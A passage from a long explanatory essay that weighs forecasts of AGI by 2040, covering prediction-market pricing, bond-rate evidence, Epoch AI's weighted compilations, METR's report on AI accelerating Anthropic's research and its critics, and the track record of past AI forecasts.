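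Traders also have to guess how the exchange will interpret its rules. If OpenAI's chief executive said in an interview that the company had "basically" built AGI, somebody on Polymarket would propose an outcome. If another person put down a deposit to challenge it, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA could end up deciding by vote. The sites that track the contract disagree about how serious this risk is. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* grades the contract C because its rules name several sources but no way to choose between them, while Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* rates the risk as low. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists misleading resolution criteria as one of the two main drawbacks of getting forecasts from prediction markets or Metaculus.

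### Fourteen years is a long time to lock up money

A real-money contract on AGI itself, with a 2040 deadline, would avoid the problem of announcements, but its price would be hard to interpret.

Suppose that the contract pays $1 at the end of 2040 and that money elsewhere earns 4% a year. In December 2026 the payment is fourteen years away, so a certain dollar at that date is worth 1 / 1.04¹⁴, or 58 cents. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance will therefore value the contract at

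0.5 × 58¢ = 29¢

A newspaper might report that the market price implies a 29% chance of AGI by 2040, even if the only trader setting it thinks the chance is 50%.

The same person also values the No contract at 29 cents, so a Yes and No pair that costs $1 is worth only 58 cents to them. They will buy either contract only below 29 cents, so they stay out of the market whenever the price of Yes is between 29 and 71 cents. Any price in that range is consistent with their 50% forecast.

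For a trade to happen at 50 cents, the buyer of Yes has to think AGI has at least an 87% chance (0.5 × 1.04¹⁴), and the buyer of No has to think it has at most a 13% chance. At any price, their estimates have to differ by at least 73 percentage points. People with moderate views have no reason to trade, so the price would come entirely from people with extreme views.

An exchange can reduce this gap by paying interest on the money it holds, as Kalshi has done. The figures below assume that traders take out the interest each year and invest it at 4%.

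| Annual interest on the stake | Value of Yes to someone who believes 50% | Smallest disagreement that allows a trade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29¢ | 73 points |
| 3% | 42¢ | 18 points |
| 4% | 50¢ | None |

Interest at the full market rate compensates traders for waiting if they would otherwise keep their money in a savings account, but traders who can earn more elsewhere still give up some return.

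Most contracts would also pay as soon as the event happened, which helps only Yes buyers. If the 50% chance of AGI is spread evenly over the fourteen years and the exchange pays no interest, the Yes contract is worth about 38 cents, because winners wait seven or eight years on average to be paid. The No contract is still worth 29 cents, because nobody can prove that AGI won't arrive by 2040 until 2040 is over. Long waits therefore tend to make prices too high for anything that could happen at any moment, which may partly explain the high prices on OpenAI's announcement.

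Traders also need to trust that the exchange will pay. Kalshi and Polymarket have been open to traders for about six years at most, less than half the fourteen years that the contract would run. A trader who sees a 10% chance that the exchange would fail to pay if AGI arrived, because it had closed or wrongly decided that AGI hadn't arrived, would value the 29-cent contract at 26 cents (0.5 × 0.9 × 58¢).

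It's harder to allow for what a dollar will be worth after AGI. If machines make most things cheap, or if everyone is dead, winning the bet is worth less than it seems. Take someone who believes 50%, would get half as much use from a dollar after AGI, and receives full interest while waiting. They break even at a price *p* when

0.5 × (1 − *p*) × ½ = 0.5 × *p*

which gives a price of 33 cents. But money could also become more valuable. A person who expects to lose their job to AGI may need a dollar twice as much afterwards, and the same calculation then gives 67 cents. The price would be a mixture of beliefs about AGI and beliefs about life after it, and traders have no way to show which is which.

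Metaculus avoids these problems because its forecasters stake nothing. But they also have little reason to be careful about 2040, because the harder AGI question can stay open until December 2199. Manifold traders bet with play money called mana, so they can't lose real money, but mana tied up in a market on 2040 isn't available for questions that resolve next month.

### What long-term interest rates imply

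The market for government bonds is far bigger than any market for bets on AGI, and some investors routinely buy thirty-year bonds. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that bond prices therefore contain a forecast of transformative AI. They define transformative AI as technology that leads either to explosive economic growth or to human extinction.

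People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. If enough of them save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest. A standard simplified formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, is

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *g*

Here *ρ* is how much people prefer having things sooner, *δ* is the yearly chance that they won't live to spend their savings, and *g* is the growth they expect in their spending. With *ρ* at 1%, *δ* near zero and *g* at 2%, the real rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 20%, the real rate would be 21%. Between 2023 and 2025, long-term inflation-protected US bonds yielded roughly 1% to 3%, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish conclude that investors were not expecting transformative AI soon.

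The argument is convincing against people who are confident of explosive growth within a few years, but it has less force against a 50% chance of AGI by 2040. If buyers think there is a 50% chance that a bond's repayment in 2056 will be worthless, because of either extinction or extreme abundance, they will pay half as much for the bond. Over thirty years, that raises the annual interest rate by about 2.3 percentage points, which would be easy to notice.

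Most people who expect AGI expect something milder. Only 35 people have answered a Metaculus question about world economic growth five years after AGI, but their median is 7.4% a year, compared with about 3% recently. If growth at that rate began in 2040 and lasted until 2056, people would be about twice as rich as otherwise, and an extra dollar would matter about half as much to them. With a 50% chance of this, the bond loses a quarter of its value and its interest rate rises by about one percentage point. Government borrowing and central banks can easily move rates by that much, so nobody could identify AGI as the cause.

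In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI by looking at US bonds around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term rates fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. In their simple model of the economy, this means investors came to expect slower growth in spending or to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. Someone who believed in rapid progress towards AGI would predict neither change. However, there were only a few major releases in those two years, and bond prices react to a lot of other news over several weeks.

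Interest rates could also fall because people take AGI seriously. Workers who fear for their jobs may save more. If most of the gains go to a small number of shareholders, everyone else has no future wealth to spend in advance. Both effects would push rates down even if AGI were close, and the simple formula leaves them out because it models the economy as one average person.

Investors may also be wrong. A fund manager who is sure that the market underestimates AGI can bet on higher rates, but might have to bear losses for a decade before others agree. Traders in a 2040 contract face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Still, bond investors have a great deal to lose, so bond prices are reasonable evidence that few large investors are planning for explosive growth before 2040.

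### Who forecasts and how much they trade

Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, and 80,000 Hours suspects that those who answer about AGI are unusually interested in AI. For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute chose whom to invite and reweighted the replies. This difference may explain a good part of the gap between Metaculus's 75% and LEAP's 22%, and their different definitions may explain some of the rest.

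Far less money is traded on AGI than on AI companies. By June 2026, 504 people had traded $78,000 on whether OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027, or about $155 each. Orrery recorded $10 of trades in one 24-hour period in May. Polymarket's contract on when Anthropic would go public had drawn $6 million by 28 October, according to The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026). Interest in the AGI announcement has also fallen. The contract for 2025 had 1,000 traders and $358,000 of trades, although those totals cover a full year.

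Many forecasters and traders may soon be AIs. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One of the companies involved, FutureSearch, lets its AI look for mispriced contracts on Kalshi, and its $100,000 portfolio had grown by 6% since June. Programs like this could make short-term prices more accurate even where few people trade. They are unlikely to do the same for contracts about 2040, because a trader who can make 6% in about three months would give up a lot by tying up money for fourteen years.

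## Compilations of many forecasts

The sources described so far put the chance of AGI by 2040 anywhere from 11% to more than 75%, and several compilers have tried to reduce that spread to a single date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, weights forecasts by how much its staff trust them. The AGI Timelines Dashboard averages the current medians from forecasting platforms and markets. AIMultiple, a technology-research site, tallies thousands of individual predictions. Compilations add no new evidence about AI, and combining forecasts helps only if they are about the same event and the forecasters haven't copied each other.

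### Ten forecasts weighted by trust

Epoch AI reviewed ten forecasts of AGI or "transformative AI", which usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Five come from models that calculate a date from stated assumptions. The other five are judgments, in which people gave dates after considering everything they knew. Eight staff members rated how likely each model was to be essentially right and how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated. Epoch used the average ratings to weight the forecasts.

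| Model | What it extrapolates | Weight | By 2050 | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Computing power | 0.50 | 47% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | Decades of failed attempts | 0.28 | 11% | after 2100 |
| Phase transitions | Past leaps in economic growth | 0.16 | 8% | after 2100 |
| Insights | The rate of major discoveries in AI | 0.03 | 8% | after 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | Technology for simulating a brain | 0.03 | 25% | 2064 |
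| Weighted average | | | 27% | 2089 |

The biological-anchors model, by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, supplies about four-fifths of the average's probability for 2050. Cotra starts from the amount of computation that nature used to produce general intelligence. One of her anchors is the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, and another is all the computation that evolution needed to create the brain. Others start from the number of parameters in the brain or the genome. She then forecasts how much computation a developer could afford for training in each year, allowing for better algorithms, cheaper hardware and bigger budgets. The chance of transformative AI by year *t* is then

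F(*t*) = P(computation needed ≤ computation affordable in year *t*)

The anchors range from about 10²⁴ operations, the low estimate for a human lifetime, to 10⁵², the high estimate for evolution. If affordable computation grew tenfold every four years, it would take 112 years to go from the lowest figure to the highest. The median of 2052 therefore depends heavily on how much weight Cotra gives each anchor.

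In 2022 she moved her own median twelve years earlier, to 2040, using the same model with different inputs. She had lowered her estimate of what a system must do to count as transformative, and she thought it more likely that scaling up deep learning would be enough.

Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors use much less information about how AI works. One version treats every year since 1956, when AI research began, as a failed attempt. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success after *n* failures. After 64 failed years, that implies a 24% chance of success between 2020 and 2040. But the rule also gives the first attempt a 50% chance, which is absurd for AI in 1956. Starting with a chance of 1 in 100 instead lowers the 2020 to 2040 figure to 11%.

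Epoch takes a weighted arithmetic mean of the models' curves, treating each weight as the chance that the model is the right one. Because the weights add up to 100%, this method gives no probability to all five models being wrong. The weights also vary a lot between staff members, with one giving Cotra's model 83% and another giving it 14%. The chance of transformative AI by 2050 is about 41% using only the first person's weights and 16% using only the second's.

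The five judgments are much closer together.

| Judgment | Weight | By 2050 | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | 0.40 | 60% | 2043 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 0.23 | 63% | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra, 2022 | 0.17 | 60% | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 44% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 0.08 | 40% | 2059 |
| Weighted geometric mean of odds | | 57% | 2045 |

Epoch pools these using the geometric mean of odds, reasoning that each is already someone's overall view. The arithmetic mean would also give 57% by 2050, so the choice of method makes little difference here.

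The Samotsvety row is Epoch's recalculation of the group's forecasts. Samotsvety had published 2041 as its average for the year when AGI becomes 50% likely. Epoch fitted a gamma curve to each of the eight members' forecasts, pooled the curves with the geometric mean of odds, and got 2043. The chance of AGI by 2100 changed more, rising from 82% under the same pooling rule to 89%, probably because a gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually.

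Epoch's review gives separate medians of 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgments. Linear interpolation between its published points gives a chance by 2040 of about 18% for the models and 42% for the judgments.

### Averaging medians and counting predictions

The AGI Timelines Dashboard avoids one of Epoch's problems because its inputs update automatically. But averaging dates only makes sense if they refer to the same event. In the second half of 2026, the medians for Metaculus's two AGI questions were September 2027 and November 2030. The midpoint, April 2029, isn't a forecast for either question, because one probably depends on an Atari game and the other on a robot.

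AIMultiple's count of thousands of forecasters probably repeats the results of the AI Impacts surveys and Metaculus, because few other sources have enough forecasters to reach a total that size. Its method also ignores how much effort or skill went into each prediction. If every forecaster gets one vote, Samotsvety's eight members have about 0.3% as much influence as the 2,778 people in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Epoch's staff, by contrast, gave Samotsvety five times as much weight as the 2022 AI Impacts survey.

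### The same opinions, counted again

Some of the forecasts in Epoch's review overlap. The review includes both Cotra's model and the personal forecast she derived from it. Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the review, including Cotra's. Samotsvety picked its members partly for their success on Metaculus. Adding the 2022 forecasting tournament would count Cotra, Metaculus and AI Impacts again, because some teams relied on them.

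Repetition doesn't necessarily make an average wrong, but it makes the agreement look stronger than it is. If *n* forecasters make errors with a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Five forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are worth about one and a half. Nobody knows the real correlation for AGI forecasts, but people who read the same reports and each other's blogs are unlikely to have a low one.

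Compilers also mix forecasts with different conditions. Epoch's average includes both AI Impacts' forecast, which assumes no major disruption, and Samotsvety's, which allows for a war over Taiwan. The effect there is probably small, but copying the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional date of 2050 into a table of unconditional dates makes that entry seven or eight years too early.

Published forecasts may also overrepresent people who expect AGI soon. Epoch included only forecasts that came with detailed explanations and were easy to turn into probabilities, and people who think AGI is imminent probably have more reason to write these than people who expect it in a hundred years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the most alarmed forecasters as a small world. It quotes three of them, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Paul Christiano,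 and notes that Cotra and Christiano are married to each other. Their warnings may be right, but they aren't three independent pieces of evidence.

### How numbers change as people copy them

Karnofsky gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch fitted a gamma curve to only the last two figures. The curve gives 24% by 2030, and the review's table lists that figure under Karnofsky's name, although he never stated it. Epoch warns that the curve probably misses important parts of his view, but anyone who copies the table can easily omit the warning.

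Copying errors also happen. A press article gives the date from AI Impacts' 2023 survey as 2040, but the published date is 2047. The article may have used the survey's result for respondents who named years, which is 2040. In Longterm Wiki's page data, the link to AIMultiple's compilation of thousands of predictions is titled "Andrej Karpathy", the name of a well-known AI researcher, so a reader could mistake the compilation for one man's opinion.

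A compiler can prevent most of these errors by copying the definition and conditions, along with the date, from the original source.

### Old forecasts in the average

The five judgments in Epoch's review date from January 2023 or earlier, before GPT-4. Two of the sources have since updated their figures. The estimated chance of AGI by 2040 rose from about 26% to 46% between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2024 surveys, and from about 51% to more than 75% on Metaculus. Updating only these two figures would raise Epoch's weighted average by about seven percentage points, from 42% to 49%, with the other 69% of the weight still based on old forecasts.

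That 49% is close to the popular 50%, but it is weak confirmation because it combines several definitions of AGI and uses weights that eight people chose years ago.

Forecasts by individuals can go out of date even faster. FutureSearch, the forecasting company whose AI trades on Kalshi, tracks how named forecasters have revised their dates. The biggest recent revision came on 10 November 2026, when the AI Futures Project published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

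Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given this milestone a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. A compilation of their forecasts made in October would have been out of date by mid-November.

### The measurement behind the revision

Most of the change came from a study of a single company, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

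The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is less precise, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

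METR is confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guesses that AI accounts for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. If the causes of the acceleration multiply together, 80% of a doubling is

2^0.8 = 1.74

which is close to their figure. The same sum gives 1.2 if the true acceleration is 1.3, and 2.4 if it is 3. The 80% is itself very uncertain, so the plausible range is wider still.

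The index may also be a poor measure of progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's concerns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR also says its estimate could be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

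Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research. METR's team had some disagreements of its own, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

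### From a faster pace to a date

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the faster pace into a date for the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to work on | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
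| Extend the growth in the speed-up from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model of AI that improves itself | 2027 |
| The AI Futures Project's own model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates agree well, but treating them as independent evidence would be double counting again, because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on other data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's progress is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, those methods will all be wrong for the same reason.

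Before METR's report, the fastest version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November 2026. The last method keeps only the runs that match METR's estimate, which treats that estimate as if it were certainly right. Suppose instead that the report was ten times more likely to appear if the speed-up was real than if it wasn't. A 4% chance is odds of 1 to 24, and multiplying by ten gives 10 to 24, or a 29% chance. The 4% may also have been too low because the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model but reached no firm conclusion. They wrote the update in a hurry and say that it may contain mistakes.

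In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found METR's result unsurprising, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting rapid acceleration for months. He thinks many people are now making a change they should have made earlier. But in a later post, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under", and worries that some forecasters treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than only possible. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown.

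### What the sceptics dispute

Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, gives the most detailed reply in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). The paper argues that METR ruled out extra computation for training as the cause, but not extra computation for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive should want to give them more computers. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experimental computation relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI gives researchers no additional help.

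Tadepalli also doubts that AI helps Anthropic's researchers as much as they say. In informal Slack polls, staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with the newest model. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, but Tadepalli had used a figure of 7 in his earlier analysis to explain the acceleration. He now calculates that a company with a sevenfold speed-up should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up factor of only about 1.3 for each researcher and 1.10 to 1.12 for overall progress.

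His two explanations don't account for all of METR's estimate. If their effects multiply, the total is about 1.4 (1.24 × 1.12), which is within METR's broad range but below the index's confidence interval. He expects AI's true contribution to be somewhat higher than OpenAI's answers imply, though. If he is right about the rest, either something else is speeding up Anthropic's research or the index overstates the improvement.

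*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) criticizes the forecasts on different grounds. It compares benchmark results with company data on real work to estimate how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a human would take. Extrapolating from benchmarks, Naam estimates that the best model available on 1 September could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That is 133 times his estimate from OpenAI's data on work inside the company and 177 times his estimate from Google's, which implies task lengths of about 12 and 9 minutes.

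This is a good reason to doubt that high benchmark scores mean AI can do long, messy projects. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data and may be further ahead. A company could also greatly speed up its research with AI that does thousands of short tasks, if people can combine the results.

### A superhuman AI researcher is not AGI

A system could replace every researcher at an AI company and still be bad at law, medicine or running a business. The AI Futures Project therefore has a separate milestone closer to AGI, "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. Lifland and colleagues give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts implied only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, although their definition of AGI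 also requires the system to be on sale.

The AI Futures Project expects the second milestone to follow the first quickly, because superhuman AI researchers would build better AI. Tadepalli replies that people who expect AGI much later usually dispute this step. AI may need data from other fields that nobody can collect quickly, and METR studied only AI research, so its report can't settle the matter. In *Updates from METR report*, however, Davidson (2026) sees the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence.

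The forecasts also assume no deliberate slowdown, which is now a big assumption. Anthropic's chief executive called for one in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. Lifland and colleagues themselves want an industry-wide pause, and if their forecast persuades enough people, the assumption will turn out to be false.

For AGI by 2040, a superhuman AI researcher matters because it would leave more than a decade for the remaining obstacles. Take someone who gives it a 50% chance in 2027, and who gives AGI by 2040 an 85% chance if it arrives then and a 45% chance if it doesn't. Their overall chance of AGI by 2040 is

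0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 45% = 65%

A sceptic might use 15%, 60% and 35% for the same three quantities and get 39%. The two disagree sharply about 2027 but much less about 2040.

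## How earlier AI forecasts turned out

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI by 2040 yet, but many narrower AI forecasts have reached their target dates. Since 2021, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Most predictions of when AI would take over whole jobs have been too early. Which record matters more for 2040 depends on whether progress towards AGI will be more like improving on tests or more like automating a job such as driving.

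### Dates that came too soon

In 1958 the computer scientists Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the human champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 39 years after the prediction. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That is close to AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and he was wrong by at least four decades.

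In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from 1950. More than a third put it roughly 15 to 25 years away. They found little difference between the predictions of experts and non-experts, or between recent predictions and those that had already failed.

Their study is good evidence that expertise in AI had not helped people predict when AGI would arrive. It is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because someone who always answers "twenty years" will eventually be right, after decades of being wrong, without having learned anything.

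AI researchers' more recent forecasts don't fit that pattern well. The AI Impacts surveys implied a wait of 45 years in 2016, as Portfolio points out, and 18 years in 2024, which is within Armstrong and Sotala's range. If researchers were habitually answering "twenty years", the wait would have stayed about the same.

More recently, driverless cars took longer than their developers expected. In 2007 six cars finished a 60-mile course through mock city streets in a race that the American military organised. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Google's sister company Waymo first let the general public ride without a human driver in October 2020, and only in part of the Phoenix area. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began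 with a small number in Austin in 2025, each with an employee in the car.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), the number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage.

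Hinton's prediction had a technical part and a practical part. The site grades only the practical part, by checking whether demand for radiologists fell. Hinton's mistake was at least partly to treat one important task as the whole job. Even if a program beat radiologists at spotting tumours on scans, they would still have other work, such as choosing the right scan, talking to other doctors and taking responsibility for the diagnosis.

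The same site, AI Forecast Ledger, lists missed predictions for 2025 by three company leaders. Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code, Musk expected AI smarter than any human, and OpenAI's Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce. Of the five predictions the site had settled by September 2026, only one had come true. But the site is small and picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average, and it relies on language models to check its verdicts.

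Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, judges company leaders less harshly in his review of the past 18 months. He thinks they were mostly a little too optimistic, and that readers would have done well to expect anything promised in six months to take six to 18. The two verdicts are compatible, because a prediction that comes true a year late is wrong if forecasts are marked only right or wrong, but the error is small for someone who wants to know whether AGI will arrive by 2040.

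### Benchmarks that fell early

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, organised a contest to forecast AI models' scores on two benchmarks, or standard tests. One was MATH, a set of competition maths problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on it by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%.

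Steinhardt did much better with his own forecasts for 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites these results as more evidence that forecasters underestimated progress, but the MATH score was slightly below his median. Both results are about what a well-calibrated forecaster should expect.

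Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament underestimated progress even more. By 2025, the institute could score four AI questions. The table, from its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
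| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' forecast of 8.6% scores 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score.

Four surprises in a row look damning, but they weren't independent. If the questions had nothing to do with each other, the chance of four outcomes that each had a probability of 20.1% or less would be

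0.201⁴ = 0.16%

or about 1 in 600. But the same advance, better language models, drove all four results. If the four were certain to rise and fall together, the chance would be nearer 1 in 5. The truth is somewhere in between, so the results show that superforecasters made one serious mistake about language models more clearly than they show a general inability to forecast AI.

The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air that year was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Correcting their AGI forecasts for excessive caution therefore makes sense only if there is reason to think they are underestimating progress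 towards AGI, as they did progress on AI benchmarks, rather than overestimating it, as they did with carbon capture.

Across all 38 resolved questions, individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The participants' median forecast was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was partly because many of the questions were about rare events or things that change slowly, which are easier to predict with simple rules than AGI is.

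### The olympiad and the hardest problem

In February 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any International Math Olympiad up to 2025, according to Manifold's page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 without doing this. They all failed problem 6, which is usually the hardest. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several systems got a perfect score a year later.

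The event Christiano gave a 4% chance didn't happen by his deadline, but it did happen within about a year afterwards. His forecast scores well, with a squared error of 0.0016 (0.04²), even though he probably underestimated the pace of progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had bet against him that an AI would win gold by 2025, and was right. In what seems to be a snapshot from shortly before the 2025 contest, Manifold traders gave an AI an 82% chance of winning gold by the end of the year.

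### A famous problem, expected around 2054

The AI Impacts surveys also ask researchers when AI will reach narrow milestones. In 2016 the combined forecasts were that AI would outperform humans at writing high-school essays by 2026, driving a truck by 2027 and writing a bestselling book by 2049. Language models were arguably good enough at school essays by 2023, three years earlier than forecast. The other two dates are still in the future.

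According to Todd, the median forecast in December 2024 was that AI would first solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium problems, and mathematicians had solved only one when the forecast was made.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to another problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians still have to validate the proof, which Todd says could take several years. He also writes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, but the headline of the Economist article he links to describes this as OpenAI's claim.

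If the proof holds up, researchers were wrong by almost three decades, though their forecast wasn't quite as bad as that sounds. A median of 2054 leaves some chance of a much earlier date. On the simple assumption used earlier for the AI Impacts curves, that an event which hasn't happened yet is equally likely in each new year, a 50% point 30 years away implies a chance within the first 21 months of

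1 − 2^(−1.75/30) = 4%

AI Impacts asks researchers to forecast when AI will be able to do more than thirty narrow tasks. Even if every forecast were well calibrated, AI would probably manage one or two of the tasks by a date that researchers had given only a 4% chance. People naturally talk about the task AI managed first, which makes the forecasts as a whole look worse than they are.

Other forecasters also expected a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 members of its expert panel, LEAP, a similar question in August and September 2025. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave at least 81% and another quarter 30% or less, according to Sarma and colleagues. The condition in this question is easier to meet than the one in the AI Impacts question,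 because a human mathematician could do part of the work. Todd himself gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

### LEAP's first results

LEAP launched in June 2025, after several of the earlier surprises, but its members still underestimated benchmark progress. In the panel's first waves, only 23% of experts predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and it is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish the best models.

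Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most members expected slower progress than Todd did. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

For two other benchmarks, the institute has published the medians.

| Benchmark | Forecast made | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | November–December 2025 | Experts: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% shortly after the survey closed |
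| METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | April–May 2026 | By the end of 2026, experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5 hours; public: 3 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |

The programming test had only 15 problems, so the apparent five-year error in the forecast rests on a few answers. The experts' forecast of 14% meant about two correct answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 33% by solving five. Earlier models had each solved at most one problem. Together, though, they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that no earlier model had, according to the page for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

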